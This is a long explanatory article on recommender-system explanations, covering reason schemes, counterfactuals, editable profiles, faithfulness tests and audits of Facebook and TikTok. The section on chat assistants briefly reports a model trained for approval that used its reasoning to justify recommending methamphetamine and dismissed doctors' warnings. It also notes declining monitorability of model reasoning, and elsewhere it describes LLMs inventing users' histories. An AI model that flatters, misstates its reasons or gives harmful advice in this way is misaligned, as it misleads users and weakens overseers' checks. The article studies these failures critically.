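Both methods need a lot of ratings, so they suit films better than phones, which most people buy only every few years. They also give users little information about the product. A bar chart showing that a fifth of similar buyers gave a phone one star is a warning, but it doesn't show why they disliked it. Chen and Wang cite research suggesting that explanations based on ratings can make people overestimate a product.

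Naveed and Ziegler designed their camera recommender, Featuristic, to add the missing reasons. Users tell it which features matter to them, and a statistical model infers other people's priorities from their ratings. Featuristic then finds people whose priorities are similar to the user's and bases both its recommendations and its explanations on their preferences. The explanations can therefore mention features, but the other people's priorities are guesses. For example, someone who rated three cameras with a long zoom highly may have liked them because they were easy to use.

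### Paths in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a network of linked facts, such as "this laptop has this operating system". Software can explain a recommendation by searching the graph for a path from the user to the product. *Why should I not follow you?* (Polleti, de Souza and Cozman, 2020) gives the example of a user who bought a laptop with a cutting-edge operating system and is recommended a phone with the same system. The designer decides in advance which kinds of path count as reasons, and the software searches for those.

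This works even if the recommender is too complex to explain, because the search uses only the graph and the recommended items. For the same reason, a path may have nothing to do with why the system ranked the phone first. Some paths are also poor reasons. A shared manufacturer, for example, matters only if the phone and laptop work better together. And a path from the user to the phone is a reason in its favour, so the designer needs another way to find drawbacks.

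### Turning a theory of reasons into code

Polleti and colleagues compare most explanations to a salesperson who only praises the goods. To generate reasons against a product as well, they drew on *Reasons for and reasons against* by the philosopher Snedegar (2018). People often picture a decision as weighing reasons on a scale with one pan per option. Reasons for an option go on its pan, but there is no obvious place for the reasons against it. The simplest solution is to treat every reason against one option as a reason for some alternative.

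Polleti and colleagues took five schemes from Snedegar's paper, four of which are versions of this idea.

| Scheme | What counts as a reason against an option | What happened in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reason for some competing option | They implemented it and recommend it |
| 2 | A reason for not choosing the option, without favouring any particular alternative | They skipped it, because it is unclear what "not this phone" means as a recommendation |
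| 3 | A reason for the alternatives taken together ("B or C or D") | In practice it gave the same reasons as scheme 1 |
| 4 | A reason for every one of the alternatives | It produced no reasons at all in their test |
| 5 | A fact that explains why the option serves some objective less well than another option does | It works only if the system knows the user's objective |

The algorithm for scheme 1 has three steps:

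1. Collect the reasons for the recommended item.
2. Collect the reasons for every other item on the list and pool them.
3. Remove from the pool any reason that also favours the recommended item.

Whatever remains is a reason against the recommended item. In symbols, where r is the recommended item and i is any other item on the list,

against(r) = (union of for(i) over all i ≠ r) − for(r).

Scheme 4 works the same way but uses the intersection instead of the union, so a reason survives only if it favours every alternative.

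Polleti and colleagues built the algorithm into Ganimedes, a system that recommends university courses. In their example, a student asks for courses on stochastic resonance, a topic in physics, and the system suggests two. It finds two reasons for the first course, but only one of them also supports the second. That shared reason can't count against either course. The other reason supports only the first course, so the system lists it as a reason against the second.

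The researchers tested this on the top four recommendations for each of 100 sampled requests. They found at least one reason for 79.3% of the recommendations. Scheme 1 produced at least one reason against 85.1% of the recommendations, and scheme 4 produced none. Scheme 1 finds more because it draws on the reasons for three other courses, while scheme 4 needs a single reason that favours all three but not the recommended one. These figures don't show whether students would care about the reasons.

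### Why the phone shop should use a different scheme

Suppose the phone shop treats any feature with a score of 7 or more as a reason to buy a phone. Battery and price then favour both B and C, and the camera favours A. Scheme 1 pools the reasons for A and C and removes the two that also favour B, which leaves the camera as the only reason against B. B's weaker camera is a real drawback, but the buyer doesn't learn that C is clearly cheaper, because the algorithm removes price from the list when B's price is also good enough to count as a reason.

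Scheme 5 avoids this by comparing how well each phone does. B is worse than C on price and than A on the camera, so price and camera both count against B. Polleti and colleagues considered this scheme unrealistic for now because systems rarely know users' objectives. The phone shop asks buyers for theirs, so it can use scheme 5.

Snedegar would also choose it. He discusses the ideas behind the other four schemes to argue against them, and holds that reasons against an option are a separate kind of reason. His main objection to scheme 1 is that a reason against an option should be about that option. A long wait at one restaurant counts against eating there, but under scheme 1 a reason to eat at a second restaurant counts equally against the first and a third. In the phone shop, a system using scheme 1 would give A's excellent camera as a reason against B, when the more useful fact may be that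 B takes blurred pictures indoors.

He objects to scheme 4 because an option can have a drawback even if some alternative is worse. For example, crowding is a drawback of a restaurant even when the one next door is more crowded, though it is no reason to go next door. Schemes 2 and 3 don't make clear how a reason for "not B" helps someone choose between A and C.

On Snedegar's own view, a reason for an option explains why it serves some objective better than every alternative, while a reason against it explains why it serves some objective worse than at least one alternative. B therefore has one reason for it (the battery) and two against it (price and camera), yet it still fits the buyer best. The shop should make clear that the battery matters most, as the explanation above does, so that buyers don't simply count the reasons.

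Scheme 5 can still leave out a serious drawback. If all three phones stop receiving security updates after two years, none is worse than the others on that point. The shop can solve this by adding "keep your present phone" to the comparison. The choice of alternatives also gives the shop a way to cheat. If it left A out, B would have the best camera on the list, and B's main weakness would disappear from the explanation.

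### The study of 31 students

Polleti and colleagues tested their idea on 31 undergraduates using a mock phone shop. Each student saw recommendations with one reason in favor of each phone and picked a phone. They then saw recommendations with one reason for and one against, and picked again. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with five statements that the second kind of explanation was better.

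Most students agreed that the second kind increased their trust, taught them more about the phones and made them more confident of choosing the best one. Their answers centred on "neither agree nor disagree" when asked whether it helped them understand why the system had recommended the phones. The researchers attribute this to their method, which generates reasons without looking inside the recommender. When the students chose again, 45% picked a different phone.

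The study is a weak test of whether drawbacks help. Everyone saw the drawbacks second, after already thinking about the phones, and some people change their minds whenever they're asked to choose again. The second explanation also contained twice as many reasons, so the students may have liked the extra information rather than the candour. A better comparison would have given another group two reasons in favour. All five statements about the second explanation were positive, which may have inflated agreement. Nobody measured whether the new choices suited the students better.

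Most students said they were more inclined to follow recommendations that included drawbacks, although the researchers had expected the drawbacks to make the recommendations less persuasive. One student wrote that balanced recommendations "could influence me more into buying the product" because they didn't feel misleading. Similarly, in one of Chen and Wang's experiments, people who used trade-off explanations based partly on reviews became more willing to buy the product they had chosen (4.12 against 3.86 out of 5).

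This helps honest shops, but it also means that shops can use candour as a sales technique. A shop that wants to sell phone A could win the buyer's trust by admitting that the phone comes in only two colours, and not mention the battery. A simple safeguard is to have the software always show the drawback that lowers the phone's score the most for this buyer, which for A compared with B is the battery.

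### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the recommendation to change. *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations* (Černý, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service that would recommend the film *Kill Bill* only if the user had given *Pulp Fiction* at least four stars.

To explain a recommendation, the software looks for the smallest change to the user's history that would push the item out of the top five or ten. It only removes past interactions or lowers ratings, because an explanation such as "We recommended this since you haven't seen that" would puzzle people. It can also favour likely changes, since someone who gave a film four stars could easily have given it three, but probably not one.

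The method needs a scoring formula that optimisation software can handle, and it can be slow. In tests on public data, the median search took 11 seconds, so Černý and colleagues suggest offering explanations only on request. A quicker approach is to look for a change that lowers the item's score below a fixed threshold. But the same change can also lower other items' scores, and in about 30% of the explanations produced this way, the item stayed in the top five or ten, so the explanation would give users a false belief about the system.

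The researchers also asked 20 people to judge explanations of cashback offers based on their card payments. Every version averaged above 4 out of 6. A fast version that relied on a score threshold had the highest average, although its lead over one of the stricter versions wasn't statistically significant. Users can't tell from reading an explanation whether the offer would really have disappeared.

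In this study, the researchers didn't allow a shop to appear in the explanation of its own offer, because "We suggest this supermarket because you shop there" isn't very interesting. The fact that the user already shops there may still be the main reason for many offers. Participants preferred short explanations, and found them more informative for small, specialised shops than for big supermarkets.

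Counterfactuals about a user's history give the system's reasons for selecting an item, which may not be reasons for the user to choose it. "Without these two purchases, we would have shown you C" gives the buyer no information about either phone. But it helps her correct the shop's recommendations if, for example, both purchases were presents.

Counterfactuals about priorities are more useful for choosing. If the buyer moved weight from battery to price, C would overtake B once price had a weight above 0.45 and battery a weight below 0.35. A would come first only if the camera made up about half the total weight. The shop could therefore add, "If price matters clearly more to you than battery life, choose C," which gives the buyer a reason and describes how the ranking works.

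### Text written by a language model

An LLM can word any of these reasons to suit the reader. For example, it can explain to a traveller what a large battery means for a long flight, and answer follow-up questions. But if it also chooses the reasons, it can argue equally fluently for either option.

It is safer to have the model only write the text. The shop calculates the advantages and drawbacks and gives them to the model along with test results for the phones. Other software then checks each claim against the data. If the model writes that B lasts two days, the software looks for a supporting test result and deletes the claim if it finds none.

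True statements can still give the wrong impression, so checking each claim separately isn't enough. "The camera is fine for everyday photos" and "The camera is much weaker than A's" may both be true of phone B. One remedy is to show people only the finished text, ask them to list the phone's drawbacks, and compare their list with the one the shop gave the model. If they miss a drawback, the text has failed to convey it.

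Meta already checks what a language model writes about its users in this way. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model reads someone's recent activity and proposes interests, such as "painting". The software then searches that person's history for videos or posts that support each interest, and drops any interest with fewer than three. In a test against reference profiles written by another language model, this raised the share of proposed interests that matched from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of reference interests that the system found from 46.2% to 28.7%. Stricter checks on product explanations would probably also remove some true and useful statements because the software couldn't confirm them.

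### Profiles that people can read and correct

If a shop shows a buyer a profile of what it assumes about her, she can correct an assumption behind many recommendations, whereas an explanation of why it recommended one phone only lets her disagree with that recommendation. Early systems produced such profiles by filling templates with keywords, according to *SciNUP* (2025). In 2022, Radlinski and colleagues proposed building recommenders around plain-language profiles that users could read and edit. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024) lists correcting the system's mistakes and protecting privacy among the hoped-for benefits.

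In most research prototypes, a language model writes the profile from a user's history, and the recommender uses this text to choose items. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes the basic edits a user might make, such as deleting a dislike that the system wrongly inferred or adding an interest in horror films. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies found recommenders that use readable profiles about as accurate as existing methods, and these profiles may be especially useful for new users.

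However, a study of music recommendations cited in *SciNUP* found that how well people felt a profile represented them correlated only weakly with how well it recommended. A designer who improves profiles only for recommendation accuracy may therefore produce descriptions that users would reject.

Most controls on large platforms are more limited than these prototypes. Guo and colleagues note that such controls usually let people adjust topics chosen by the service, the accounts they follow or individual items. Their examples include controls that TikTok announced in 2025. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", which uses Meta's CLEAR system, goes further by showing people some of the interests it has inferred and letting them remove these or add others in their own words. Their edits take priority over anything the system infers later.

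In Meta's own evaluation, 393 users rated 7,261 of these interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. When users rejected an interest, 41% of the time they said they had watched such content without being interested in it, and 29% of the time they said the interest had been temporary.

People also need to know that their edits have an effect. On average, 79.6% of the interests that users added were followed by a matching video later the same day. That share fell by 33.5 percentage points in an experiment that switched off the parts of the system that respond to additions. This suggests that nearly half of new interests would have been followed by a matching video anyway, so someone who adds "painting" and then sees a painting video can't be sure that the edit caused it.

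Users liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their stated interests and 9.90% of the other recommendations, but they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. A platform that judged the feature by viewing time alone might decide to give users' stated interests less weight.

An editable profile also doesn't show everything behind a recommendation. "Your Algorithm" displays only some of the interests that Instagram uses, and the ranking also uses information that Meta doesn't put into words. A user could correct every line of the profile and still get recommendations for reasons it doesn't show.

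## Checking that the stated reason is the real one

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states why the system selected an item. Checking facts about the product can't show whether an explanation is faithful. For example, when the shop that ranks phones by clicks tells buyers that it recommends phone A for its excellent camera, software that checks this claim against test results finds no error, because the camera is excellent. But the shop would have recommended A for its clicks anyway.

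Plausible explanations are often unfaithful because of the way companies produce them. One model ranks the items, and then another writes a sentence about the top item without access to the first model's calculations. Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) point out in *From latent factors to language* that most methods that use LLMs explain an opaque recommender after the fact. The writing model nearly always finds a connection between the product and the buyer, since most phones have some good feature. If the shop then keeps the sentences that buyers like best, it selects them for how convincing they are.

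### Taking the stated factor away

The most direct test is to remove the stated factor, rerun the ranking and see whether the item moves. The shop that ranks by clicks could do this for phone A.

| What the model sees | A's predicted click rate | Order (B has 0.08, C has 0.07) |
|---|---|---|
| A as it is | 0.12 | A, B, C |
| A without its camera score | 0.11 | A, B, C |
| A without its discount badge | 0.06 | B, C, A |

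A stays first without its camera score but drops to last place without its discount badge, so "because of its camera" fails the test and "because of its discount badge" passes. The camera does add 0.01 to A's lead of 0.04 over B, so the shop could truthfully say that the camera helped a little.

The tester has to decide whether to leave A's camera score blank or replace it with another value. If only old phones lack a camera score in the shop's data, the model may treat a blank score as a sign of age, and A's predicted click rate will fall because the phone seems old. Giving A the same camera score as B avoids this. It also helps explain why the shop put A ahead of B, which a buyer is more likely to want to know. But the model may still infer from A's photographs and reviews that it has a good camera, so changing only the score can understate the camera's influence.

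Recommendations in a live feed vary even when nobody has changed anything. So Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, ran pairs of automated accounts that behaved identically to measure how much two feeds differ by chance. A change in the feed counts as evidence only if it is larger than this chance difference.

### Factors that work together

Removing one factor at a time can miss the real reason. For example, the shop that ranks by clicks times margin earns €60 on A and €30 on B, and B's score is 0.08 × 30 = 2.40.

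| Change to phone A | A's score | First place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 × 60 = 7.20 | A |
| No camera score | 0.11 × 60 = 6.60 | A |
| No discount badge | 0.06 × 60 = 3.60 | A |
| Same margin as B | 0.12 × 30 = 3.60 | A |
| No badge and same margin as B | 0.06 × 30 = 1.80 | B |

The badge and the margin each fail the test when removed alone, because the other is enough to keep A on top. An auditor who stopped there would wrongly conclude that neither mattered, even though A would lose first place if both were removed.

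One remedy is to calculate each factor's average contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, called its Shapley value. Without the badge and the extra margin, A scores 1.80. Adding the badge first raises the score by 1.80, and adding it second raises it by 3.60, so its average contribution is 2.70. The extra margin also contributes 2.70. Together they account for the whole difference between 1.80 and 7.20. But the number of combinations doubles with each added factor, and 20 factors have more than a million. Auditors of large systems can test only a sample, or the pairs they suspect.

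More basically, an explanation can pass the test and still leave out the objective. "Because of its discount badge" is correct for the click-ranking shop, but a buyer may take it to mean that the shop looks for bargains. The badge counts only because people click on badges, and it would count just as much if the shop had raised the price the day before. No change to phone A will reveal this, because the objective applies equally to every phone. The auditor has to change the objective instead, for example by ranking the same phones by fit.

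### Predicting the system's other choices

People who read an accurate explanation of a system should get better at predicting what it will do. A buyer who learns that the shop recommended A for its camera would expect A to stay first if it lost its discount badge, and would expect a buyer who cares mostly about battery life to see B first. Both predictions are wrong for the click-ranking shop, so this test is useful for catching explanations that each sound right but are inconsistent with each other.

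The test needs a comparison group that sees the recommendations without the explanations, because people can guess a lot from the recommendations alone. Suppose this group correctly predicts the top phone for 60% of new buyers, and the group that also read the explanations does so for 61%. Then the explanations taught people almost nothing about the system, even if people liked reading them. The testers also have to choose cases in which the top phone varies, because otherwise people can score well by always naming the same phone.

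People may misunderstand a true explanation, so a poor result on the prediction test doesn't prove that the explanations were false. The removal test is better for checking whether the shop stated the right factor, and the prediction test for checking whether people understood it.

### Comparing explanations with records

The shop can also check explanations against its own records. If the click model never received the camera score, the score can't have put A first, though the photographs might have. If the explanation mentions something the buyer did, such as looking at cameras last week, her history should contain it. The training code shows what the model maximises, so if that code rewards clicks, an explanation that the shop "finds the phone that suits you best" is false.

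Records are especially useful for finding an objective that the stated reason leaves out, but outsiders rarely have them. X's published weights are a partial exception. Researchers studying other platforms have had to set up situations where they already know part of the answer.

### Facebook's explanations of advertisements

Advertisers know whom they asked a platform to target, so researchers can learn something about its explanations by buying advertisements. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, did this on Facebook, which had added a "Why am I seeing this?" button to advertisements. They wrote a browser extension that recorded the advertisements people saw and Facebook's explanations of them. It collected 26,173 advertisements from 35 users, mostly colleagues and relatives. The researchers then ran 135 advertising campaigns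 aimed at these users, and 96 reached at least one.

In 79 of the campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three characteristics at once, but Facebook's explanations never gave more than one of them. When the characteristics were of the same type, such as two interests, Facebook always showed the most common one. For example, the explanation for a campaign aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) mentioned only video games.

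When an advertiser requires two characteristics, the more common one is usually the worse explanation for why someone saw the advertisement, because the rarer one narrows the audience more. Andreou and colleagues warn that an advertiser could hide a sensitive or discriminatory choice by adding a characteristic that almost everyone has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which applied to two billion people. Removing that requirement would hardly change the audience, so it would fail the removal test as an explanation.

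Facebook also suggested reasons that didn't exist. In 65 campaigns the researchers set no location, yet every explanation said that the advertiser might want to reach people in a particular place, which was the user's location at the time. Facebook introduced this with "There may be other reasons", so the researchers call these explanations misleading. They reserve "incorrect" for false reasons that Facebook states outright.

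The sample was small, but one clear case is enough to show that explanations can be incomplete or misleading. The sample size matters more for the rule about common characteristics, which the researchers present as a likely pattern. The audit also covered only the advertiser's choices. Facebook then ran an auction to decide which of the eligible advertisements each user saw, and the explanations left this out. Meta has since moved more of the targeting from advertisers to its own AI, so an accurate list of an advertiser's choices would now explain less.

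### TikTok's explanations of videos

TikTok often explains its recommendations by citing what the user has done, which researchers can check if they control the account. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts and knew everything each account had done. One account had never commented on anything, but TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. The explanations also always included generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country. Popularity may well have influenced the ranking, but it doesn't explain why TikTok chose one popular video over another.

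Audits like this can go out of date quickly. In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier tests of what affects TikTok's feed, though not the test of its explanations. Their accounts watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. An earlier audit had found that following an account had the strongest effect on later recommendations. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching a video now did, and that this effect grew with watch time. They could also reach completely different conclusions from the same data by choosing another measure.

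Researchers who audited TikTok with automated accounts requested the accounts' data under European privacy law and found that the recommender may have ignored some of their likes and follows. So if an automated account likes cooking videos and TikTok's explanations never mention those likes, the explanations may be incomplete, or the likes may never have registered. The finding of Mousavi and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because it concerns comments that nobody tried to make.

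A later audit, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), tests TikTok's user controls with a method that works in the mobile app, while earlier studies mainly used the website. Users had complained that pressing "Not Interested" didn't stop similar videos from appearing. A button's label is also a claim about how the system works, and researchers can check it the same way, by pressing the button on one account and comparing its feed with the feed of an account where they didn't press it.

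### Whether users notice

If users could recognise an unfaithful explanation, companies could rely on their complaints. Two user studies suggest that they usually can't.

Manderlier and colleagues built a film recommender that people can read. It describes every viewer as a mixture of five types, and each type has a predicted rating for each film. An LLM gave the types names such as "The Thought Provoker" and "The Thrill Seeker". The viewer's predicted rating is the average of the types' ratings, weighted by the viewer's mixture. For example, suppose a viewer is 50% Thought Provoker, 30% Thrill Seeker and 20% "Nostalgic Visionary", and these types would give a film 4.6, 4.2 and 3.0. The prediction is then

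0.5 × 4.6 + 0.3 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 4.16.

In the study, 326 students and staff at a Belgian university each rated three recommended films. One group saw no explanations. A second saw explanations that an LLM had based on the types, a third saw explanations based on films they had liked, such as "like *Ocean's Eleven* and *Ex Machina*", and a fourth saw a combination. The explanations based on liked films weren't faithful, because the recommender doesn't compare new films with old ones. It uses the viewer's past ratings only to determine the mixture of types.

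People nevertheless rated the explanations based on liked films as more transparent than those based on the types. They agreed more strongly that these explanations helped them understand why they got the recommendation, and even how the system worked. The differences were statistically significant but small. The two kinds scored about equally on helping people judge whether they would like the film, and the combination scored lowest.

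The study is weaker evidence against faithful explanations than it first appears, because the explanations based on the types weren't very faithful either. The researchers had told the LLM not to mention the types' weights and to "spark curiosity and interest". It wrote about epic stories and deep characters, and some participants complained that the explanations could apply to any film. The recommender had also picked the three films at random from up to 20 with a predicted rating of at least 4. Each time it picked, a film with a predicted rating of 5 was only 25% more likely to be drawn than one with a 4. Chance was therefore a large part of why a viewer saw one of these films rather than another, and none of the explanations mentioned it.

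Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) went further in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* by deliberately including explanations that couldn't be true. Their recommender finds films by following links in a knowledge graph, so the path it takes is the reason it selects a film. One path led from *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, through the category "drama film" to *Dark Water*. The researchers had an LLM write explanations from different sets of information. Fourteen language models rated all the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including transparency and persuasiveness, and 216 people rated a sample on the same qualities.

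| What the LLM knew, apart from the film | People's average rating | Language models' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender's path | 3.12 | 2.61 |
| Films the user had watched | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Those films, and that the reader was a layperson | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| The same, and that the aim was transparency | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| Only that the reader was a layperson and the aim was transparency | 3.63 | 3.55 |

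In the last case, the LLM knew nothing about the user or the recommender, so it made up which films the user had watched or which genres the user liked. People rated these invented explanations highest and gave the lowest ratings to the only explanations based on the real path.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the explanations based on the path averaged one sentence and about 28 words, and people generally rated longer explanations higher (a correlation of 0.46). Second, participants were judging recommendations for someone else, so they had little chance of noticing an invented history. A real user would probably object to being told that she loved a film she had never seen, but she would be no better than the participants at noticing a false explanation if it named films she had watched and was false only about the system.

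Both studies show that a company can't use satisfaction ratings to find faithful explanations. If it tests several versions and keeps the one people like best, it may well keep a false one. Replacing the human raters with language models wouldn't help, as the table shows. The company should first reject explanations that fail the removal test or contradict its records, then ask users which remaining explanation is clearest.

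Some of the disadvantage of true explanations also looks avoidable. Participants in the first study wanted more specific reasons, and the recommender had them. It could have shown that viewers who like dark psychological films tend to rate the recommended film highly, and that the user's ratings resemble theirs.

### When a chat assistant explains itself

A chat assistant that both picks the phone and writes the reasons has no separate ranking for a tester to run again. But the tester can give it the same three product descriptions many times, with and without phone A's discount badge, and in different orders. Suppose it recommends A in 80 of 100 conversations with the badge and in 45 of 100 without it, but mentions the badge in only 3. The badge then has a large effect on the advice, and the explanations almost always leave it out.

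A single pair of conversations isn't enough to show this, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Wardatzky and colleagues asked 14 models to repeat the same ratings five times at a setting that allows a little randomness. Eight of them gave identical answers less than half the time.

Their study also includes a measurement of this kind, although they designed it for another purpose. They asked the models how good each film recommendation was and how well it fitted the user's taste. Changing only the explanation, while keeping the film and the user's history the same, affected every model's judgment of the film. DeepSeek's average rating ranged from 1.33 to 3.11 across kinds of explanation, and that of Claude, the most stable model, ranged from 1.74 to 2.55. The models also gave a short reason for each rating, but the researchers didn't test whether those reasons mentioned the influence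 of the explanation's wording.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be an accurate record of how they decided. Manderlier and colleagues chose a DeepSeek model partly because they thought its reasoning helped them see how it had arrived at an explanation. It may have helped, but the model also generates the reasoning, so it needs the same tests as the final answer. In the experiments on training chatbots for users' approval, a model used its reasoning to justify recommending methamphetamine by dismissing the doctors who warned against it. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that monitorability had declined, so reading a model's reasoning has become a less dependable way to check it.

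An LLM's explanations also depend on the information it receives. When Wardatzky and colleagues gave the LLM the recommender's path, its explanations used that path, and they still used only the path when the LLM also had the user's history. They checked only ten examples of each kind, but the result supports having one program make the choice and an LLM put the actual reasons for it into words. A shop that lets the LLM choose as well can measure how a badge or a list's order affects the choice, but it has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

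### Using only models that people can read

A shop can avoid much of this checking by ranking with a formula simple enough to read. With the fit score, for example, anyone can see how much each feature adds to or subtracts from B's lead over A. The shop could still print a different reason beside the phone, but a one-line program could catch the mismatch.

Simple models can be less accurate than complex ones, which is the usual objection to them. A formula with three features will miss patterns that a neural network finds in millions of purchases. But extra complexity doesn't always help. Manderlier and colleagues tried their film recommender with 3, 5 and 10 types of viewer. Adding types cut its typical error from 0.72 to 0.61 points on the ratings it had learned from, but raised it from 0.83 to 0.89 on ratings it hadn't seen. The version with three types was the easiest to read and the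 most accurate on unseen ratings, though the researchers chose five types as a compromise.

They conclude that a readable recommender can also perform well, noting that people liked the films even without explanations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they didn't compare their recommender with an opaque one, and all the recommendations came from 100 films chosen largely for popularity. The loss of accuracy could be much larger for a feed that has to choose among millions of new posts.

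Many systems could combine the two approaches. X already does in a sense, by applying readable weights to a neural network's predictions. A reader can see that a post ranked higher because the network predicted a high chance of a reply, but not why it predicted that. The phone shop could use a neural network for a less important task, estimating from reviews how good each camera is in low light, and could check the estimates against photographs. The readable formula would then combine the estimates with the buyer's weights.

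The loss in accuracy also depends on what the model is meant to predict. If the fit formula predicts clicks less well than a neural network does, the shop may lose sales, but the buyer hasn't lost anything she asked for. Her loss depends on how often the formula recommends a phone that suits her less well than the one the network would have chosen if trained on fit. She would gain from an opaque model only in those cases, so the shop could limit its use to them.

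## Presenting reasons and testing whether people choose better

A buyer can choose the wrong phone even when the explanation states the real reason for a recommendation. She may skip the explanation, misread it or let a small advantage outweigh a serious drawback. The shop therefore has to decide what would count as a good result and then test its explanations on buyers.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, distinguished two goals for an explanation: getting more people to accept an item, and helping people judge how satisfied they would be with it. Researchers now usually call the first persuasiveness, whether or not the item is good for the user, and the second effectiveness, which requires that the user judge the item correctly. An explanation can be both persuasive and effective when a phone suits the buyer, but an effective explanation of an unsuitable phone puts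 her off buying it.

### Rating an item before and after trying it

Bilgic and Mooney had users of a book recommender rate each book twice. Users first rated how much they expected to like the book, based only on the explanation. They then read the book's Amazon page, because reading several whole books would have taken too long, and rated it again. If the first ratings are higher than the second, the explanation has oversold the books.

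The researchers compared three styles of explanation. The first was a chart of how readers with similar tastes had rated the book. The second listed words describing the book that matched the user's tastes, and the third listed the books whose ratings from the user had most influenced the recommendation. The chart led people to overestimate the books, while the other two styles led to significantly more accurate estimates.

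In an earlier study of film recommendations, *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (Herlocker and colleagues, 2000), a chart of this kind was the most persuasive of 21 explanations. A company that tests only whether people accept its recommendations could therefore easily choose an explanation style that misleads them.

An Amazon page is an imperfect substitute for a book, since the page is also meant to sell the book. A phone shop could run a better test by lending people the phone for a week.

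### Pleasing users without helping them

Persuasiveness and effectiveness are two of the seven aims of explanations that Tintarev and Masthoff identified. The others are transparency (telling users how the system chose), scrutability (letting them correct it), trust, efficiency (saving them time) and satisfaction (making the system pleasant to use). *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) still uses this list.

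These aims can conflict. A full account of the ranking may be transparent but slow to read, and an explanation can make a shop pleasant to use while teaching buyers nothing about the phones it sells. Tintarev and Masthoff found a similar conflict in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Explanations for Recommender Systems* (2012), which reports four studies of films and cameras. They compared simple explanations that mentioned features the user cared about with explanations that weren't personalised. Contrary to their expectations, personalisation made people's judgments of the items less accurate, although it may have made people more satisfied.

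One possible reason is that a sentence such as "This film stars your favourite actress" fills the available space with one attraction and gives little information about what the film is like. The shop that ranks phones by fit also tailors its explanations, so this result is a reason for caution. But its explanations cover several features and include drawbacks, and the studies don't show whether personalising that kind of explanation does harm.

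Tintarev and Masthoff also found two ways the before-and-after test can mislead. First, some people decline to rate an item from the explanation because it tells them too little, and if the researchers drop these people, an uninformative explanation can look accurate. Second, if most people end up giving most films a 4, an explanation that makes everybody guess 4 will produce a small gap between the before and after ratings, even though it doesn't help anyone tell a good film from a bad one.

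### A trial of two explanations

Suppose the phone shop tests two explanations, X and Y, with invented results. Ten buyers read X, rate the phone from 1 to 5, and rate it again after using it for a week. Ten others do the same with Y. The average rating falls from 4.3 to 3.4 for X, so X oversells the phone by 0.9 points. For Y it falls from 3.7 to 3.6, only 0.1 points. A shop that wanted sales would choose X, but Y would seem the clear choice if the shop wanted buyers to judge phones correctly.

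But an average gap near zero can hide large errors, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Two different sets of ratings could produce Y's averages. In the first, nine buyers predict their later rating exactly and one predicts a rating one point too high. In the second, three buyers expect to give a 5 but later give a 2, and three expect to give a 2 but later give a 5. The other four expect to give a 4; three do, and one gives a 3. For X, suppose nine buyers predict a rating one point too high and one predicts exactly. The table assumes that buyers accept a phone if they expect to rate it at least 4.

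| | X | Y with small errors | Y with large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating before | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Average rating after | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Average gap | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average absolute error | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Buyers who accept the phone | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Buyers who accept it and then rate it below 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Buyers who refuse it but would have rated it 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

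The absolute error ignores the direction of each buyer's mistake, so mistakes can't cancel out. By this measure, Y with large errors is worse than X. More of Y's buyers end up with a phone they don't much like, and three miss one they would have loved.

Shops usually hear only from people who bought the phone. In the last column, the seven who accept it expect to rate it 4.4 on average and later rate it 3.0, so the shop would see a gap of 1.4. It would never find out about the three who turned the phone down. To learn about them, it would have to lend the phone to some people who didn't want it.

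The trial also needs phones that suit the buyers badly. If every phone is a good match, an explanation that makes people accept anything will get a perfect score. The shop should also ask about regret after a few months, since a week may be too short for buyers to learn how well a phone suits them. It should compare its explanations with no explanation and with one that gives no real information, because people may respond to being given a reason at all, regardless of its content.

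### Explanations with nothing in them

In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. For a small number of copies, 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why she should go first.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested explanations in a mock diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanation. Ten saw explanations without content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten saw real explanations of how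 the app used the mother's details, along with how certain it was.

Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad. Four people chose it in the group with empty explanations, and four in the group with real ones. Both groups that got explanations reported trusting the app more than the group without them did, and they were about equally satisfied with how much the app had explained.

With ten people in each group, this is weak evidence. By a standard exact test, a difference as large as 0 against 4 would occur by chance about 9% of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also contained a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people who followed it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

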